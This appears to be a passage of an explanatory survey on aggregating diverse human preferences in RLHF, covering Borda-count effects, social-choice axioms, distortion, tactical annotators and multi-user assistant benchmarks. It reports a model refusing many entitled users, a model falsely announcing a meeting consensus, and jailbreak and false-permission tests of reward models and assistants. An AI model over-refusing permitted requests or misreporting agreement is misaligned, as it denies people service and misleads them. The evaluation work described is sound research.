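P(a beats b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

This is Ramachandran and Amir's noisy-choice formula with two options and β = 1. Training finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable (maximum likelihood), as though one noisy person had made all of them.

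Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied reward models trained on choices made by people with different preferences. They call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, "hidden context". They proved that when there is hidden context, the model's scores rank answers by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

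Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of comparisons that each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, so reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards B, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. This happens because fitting the scores by maximum likelihood makes each answer's predicted shares add up to its observed total. An answer with a higher score has higher predicted shares, so the order of the scores matches the order of the totals. In this example, the best-fitting scores predict that people choose A over B only 42 per cent of the time.

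Everyone ranks C below B, but including C changes the result. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Developers can therefore change what the model learns just by choosing which answers annotators compare. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal to reweight the training data so that near-copies of an answer do not distort the outcome.

B may still be the better choice if the majority like it almost as much as A and the minority can't stand A, because B then gives people more utility in total. But suppose the 60% majority value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the minority value A at 0 and B at 0.2. A is then worth 0.6 on average and B only 0.14. If people always pick the answer they prefer, the comparisons are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data.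 They also found that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent random draws from the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. This case resembles the like-minded teachers of Noothigattu and colleagues.

Their example of harm is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −0.1 to the 80 per cent of users who find it a small nuisance, and 1 to the other 20 per cent. Its average value is 0.12, but users vote 80 to 20 against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

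### Annotators with different instructions

Developers can also introduce hidden context. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some annotators judged which answer was more helpful, and others judged which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of judgments and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer.

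| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer above a safe one | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show results for their remedy, in which the reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over scores. The distribution is wide for an answer that some annotators would praise and others condemn. The cautious version ranks answers by a score near the bottom of the distribution, so a helpful but dangerous answer ranks low. This nearly halves the rate of 25.1 per cent and lowers accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The experiment tested only the reward models, so it does not show how a language model trained on the cautious scores would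 behave.

### Preferences that everyone shares

In 2024, Conitzer and others stated their position in the title of a paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, developed a mathematical case for the same view. They argue that maximum likelihood suits people who disagree only by mistake, but not people with different values. Ge and colleagues therefore judge methods by axioms, which are basic requirements for combining preferences. They concentrate on two:

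- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator ranks a above b, the reward model must do so too.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to represent it, the reward model must produce that ranking.

The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second. In the example above, the majority ranking is A, B, C, while the scores give B, A, C. Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model can violate even the first axiom if its reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in Abbeel and Ng's work. A reward model has this form when it keeps a language model's internal features fixed and trains only the weights on them.

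In an example based on their proof, three answers have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), where the first number measures detail and the second friendliness. Sixty per cent of annotators like detail and rank the answers in that order, while the other 40 per cent dislike detail and rank them in reverse. Both groups like friendliness. The weights on detail and friendliness are (1, 2) in the first group and (−2, 1) in the second.

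Since the two rankings are mirror images, the best fit puts the first answer as far above the second as the second is above the third. Detail alone produces these equal steps, so the reward model gives friendliness a weight of zero. If we add a version of each answer that is 0.01 friendlier and 0.01 less detailed, everyone prefers the new versions, but the reward model ranks them below the originals, even if its training data include comparisons with the new versions.

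Ge and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond the Bradley–Terry formula to a broad family of training methods that penalise disagreement with annotators through a convex function, which covers the functions that developers commonly use. They also proved that, in this linear setting, any rule that uses only the majority preference on each pair must violate Pareto optimality. They designed a rule that satisfies both axioms, building on Copeland's method, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a practical algorithm that violated the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real data.

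The first failure occurs because a single set of weights cannot represent every ranking. A reward model that could give each answer any score would respect unanimous preferences, so larger and more flexible reward models should have less trouble doing so, but they would still violate majority consistency. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a more basic difficulty with the comparison to voting, which Dai and Fleisig raised in 2024. An election has a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers, and the model itself changes while developers collect the data. A guarantee about the answers people compared may not hold for the answers the model gives later.

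### How much welfare reward learning can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the loss in average utility by distortion, the worst-case ratio that Fickinger and colleagues used for their mechanism in 2020. They assumed an unlimited number of users, whose utilities all lie between 0 and 1 and who all choose by the noisy formula with the same β. As with Ana's heating choices, the noise provides information about how strongly people feel.

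This information is incomplete, because the formula flattens out when preferences are strong. At β = 5, a person who values one answer 0.5 more than another picks it 92 per cent of the time. Doubling the difference raises this to only 99 per cent. Suppose 20 per cent of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 80 per cent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A is worth 0.2 on average and each of the others 0.08, yet A wins only 50.1 per cent of its comparisons. With slightly different numbers it would win exactly half, and no method could then tell A from the rest if each user made only one comparison.

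With many possible answers and one comparison per user, Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.3 at β = 2, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. If users make several comparisons each, a method might learn more from the pattern of each person's choices. The bound still applies to any method that, like the common ones, gives little weight to an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer.

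If training can change the language model without limit, RLHF selects the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at most the square of this bound, or about 6.4 at β = 5. In practice, developers penalise changes that take the model too far from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues proved that, with such a limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Here is an example with β = 5:

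| | Value to 97.5% of users | Value to 2.5% of users | Average value | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | – |

If nearly all the comparisons involve C, B gets a slightly higher score than A. If the starting model also almost never produces C and has to stay close to its original behaviour, training can only shift it between A and B. It shifts towards B, which has the higher score, so users get about an eighth of what A would give them. A would beat B in 71 per cent of direct comparisons, but the data contain too few of these to affect the scores.

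Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy within the same limit, as in the contests that Cai and colleagues survey. Since A and B compete directly, it chooses A. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion never exceeds the lower bound above, whichever pairs people compare and however tight the limit is. The proof works because the policy must win at least half of its comparisons with the best available policy, and the noisy-choice formula limits how much less its answers can be worth, on average, when it does.

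These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting model itself. They also assume that everyone has the same β, so if one person answers more decisively than another who cares just as much, the method infers that the first cares more. A model that does well on average may still serve a minority badly.

### Annotators who vote tactically

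An annotator does not bear the consequences of the answer she picks, so her choice is only a vote and Gibbard's theorem applies in full.

The Borda count is especially easy to manipulate. In the example with answers A, B and C, people who like A best can lower B's total by claiming to like B least. If 21 per cent of all annotators do this, B's total falls from 1.4 to 1.19, and A wins with 1.2.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies annotators who compare fixed pairs of answers and may choose as though they had different preferences. It proves that a single dishonest annotator can make one published method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In the paper's example, this annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody.

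Complete protection can also greatly reduce average welfare. The paper uses Gibbard's theorem to show that, with k annotators, any method under which honesty is always best can achieve as little as 1/k of the best average welfare. For example, five annotators might each have a favourite answer worth 1 to that annotator and 0 to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to all five. If the developers obey one annotator at random, nobody gains by lying, but the average utility is 0.2 instead of the 0.99 that the compromise would give.

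The paper's alternative allows a small incentive to lie:

1. It estimates each annotator's feature weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it finds the medians that are possible given those margins.
3. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case value under these medians.

The incentive to lie shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so four times as many comparisons halve it. One part of the bound on lost welfare shrinks as the number of annotators grows, but the second part grows in proportion to that number. Doubling the annotators therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part constant.

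These guarantees assume that a policy can adjust every feature independently. The best policy then turns each feature all the way up or down, depending on whether its weight is positive or negative. The median weight is positive when most annotators want more of the feature, so each feature is decided by a majority vote between two options, and annotators never gain by lying in such a vote. In practice, features often depend on one another. For example, a more detailed answer usually takes longer to read. The majority can also outvote people with stronger feelings. If three of five annotators slightly enjoy jokes and the other two hate them, the policy will include as many jokes as possible.

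Other researchers have designed payments that reward honest feedback. Fickinger and colleagues ruled payments out of their model, but payments seem more realistic for annotators, many of whom are already paid for their work. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes payments as often impractical. It also describes a method by Hao and Duan that gives more weight to annotators who prove accurate over time. This weighting makes sense if the annotators are judging the same thing, but accuracy is hard to define when they want different things. Cai and colleagues conclude from this and related work that combining conflicting preferences is partly a problem of mechanism design.

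The theorems show that annotators could gain by lying, but not that they do lie. An annotator who is paid to follow written guidelines and never uses the finished model has little reason to steer it. Users have more reason to do so if their ratings help train a model they use every day.

### One assistant, several users

Annotators influence a model before anyone uses it, but conflicts can also arise during use, when a company gives one assistant to a whole team. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, first released in April 2026, Yang, Zhu and colleagues describe this as a problem with multiple principals and cite the 2020 work on multi-principal assistance games. They point out that developers usually train models on conversations with one user. The chat systems they tested had no separate roles for different people, so messages from the whole team reached the model as one user's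 text with names attached.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models in three simulated office scenarios:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive orders a halt to new development while an engineer asks to continue it. The model has to decide which instructions to accept and then carry them out.
- **Access control.** The model guards confidential information, such as a salary database. It should answer the head of human resources and refuse an engineer, who may falsely claim to have permission.
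- **Scheduling a meeting.** The model has to find a time that suits all the required participants, some of whom reveal when they are free only if it asks them.

The table gives six of the results as scores out of 100. "Selection" measures whether the model accepted the right instructions, and "service" measures whether authorised people got the information they asked for.

| Model | Selection | Carrying out instructions | Privacy | Service | Meetings |
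|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

GLM-5.3 had the best average but still failed to arrange one in five meetings. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked confidential information, partly because it refused many people who were entitled to it. Its accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2 when users' requests were compatible to 86.8 when they conflicted. Some models also protected privacy less well as conversations grew longer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

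Yang and colleagues then reran the meeting tasks on four of the models with the same constraints, but with one organiser answering for all the participants. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 63 to 94 per cent when participants gave their availability at the start. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping track of several people rather than from finding a suitable time.

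The presence of other users affected privacy differently from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 20 points over a conversation with several users, but by only about 7 when it was alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 never leaked in the group conversations but leaked in 32 per cent of those with the attacker alone. All four models served authorised people better when nobody else was in the conversation.

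In the access and meeting scenarios, another language model simulated the users. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a weaker model, meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points, so the absolute scores depend on how well the simulated users negotiate.

### Rules outside the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, a paper from June 2026, put the rules about permission and authority into ordinary code around the language model. Their system has four parts:

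1. A gatekeeper records what each user may see, using the organisation's stated policy.
2. A mediator decides whose instructions take priority and writes a plan for each user.
3. Separate copies of the model answer the users, and each copy sees only one user's conversation.
4. A checker inspects every answer before the user receives it. If it finds confidential information that the user may not see, it replaces the answer with a refusal.

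Fan and colleagues tested the system with four language models on the first two scenarios of Yang and colleagues. With a DeepSeek model, the privacy score rose from 0.926 to 1.000 and the score for service to authorised users rose from 0.597 to 0.989. The privacy score was also 1.000 with the other three models. With an OpenAI model, accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 31 to 78 per cent.

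The perfect privacy score is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark counts a leak when an answer contains a term from a list of protected terms, and the checker blocks answers that contain those same terms. An answer that described a salary as "just under six figures" could pass both tests. With DeepSeek, the score was only 0.932 before this final check, which produced nearly all of the improvement in privacy.

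The system also ran the benchmark's own automatic tests on its answers to instructions and asked the model to correct any errors, which gave it an advantage over the baseline. But this explains only part of the improvement. For the OpenAI model, accuracy on compatible requests rose from 42 to 83 per cent before any corrections, and to 91 after them. Fan and colleagues did not test the system on meetings, the hardest of the three scenarios.

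### What remains of the assistance game

As in an assistance game, a machine trained with RLHF learns what people want from what they do, but it does not remain uncertain about what they want. Standard training reduces everyone's choices to one score per answer and then treats that score as the goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues restore some uncertainty by estimating a distribution of scores for each answer, but these distributions describe disagreement among annotators and do not narrow as the machine talks to a particular user.

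An assistant in an assistance game could ask the student whether she needs financial help. If the question lowers every student's payoff by 0.02, asking and then telling only low-income students about the Pell Grant gives an average payoff of 0.18, compared with 0.12 for telling everyone and 0 for telling no one. Unlike Ana and Ben, who have to share one temperature, two students can get different answers, so part of the conflict among annotators exists only because developers pool the annotators' choices.

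RLHF stops treating people as players in a game. Work on strategic annotators treats them as players again, but they act only once, before the machine does anything, and they play mainly against one another. They also lose the chance to teach the machine. In the work on strategyproof RLHF, developers choose the pairs of responses that annotators compare, and annotators depart from honest choices only to steer the result.

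With assistants for teams, people again act alongside the machine and respond to it, but they mostly state what they want, and the benchmark specifies who has authority over whom. Yang and colleagues describe their tests as measuring compliance with explicit rules and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. Harness-MU leaves even less for the machine to learn, because its code fixes permissions and priorities before the model writes anything.

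Scheduling a meeting comes closest to an assistance game, because the machine has to learn something only the participants know, and asking takes time. Weaker models often failed to ask. Llama 3 70B often settled on a time before it had everyone's availability, and in one conversation it announced a consensus even though a participant had said the time didn't work for them.
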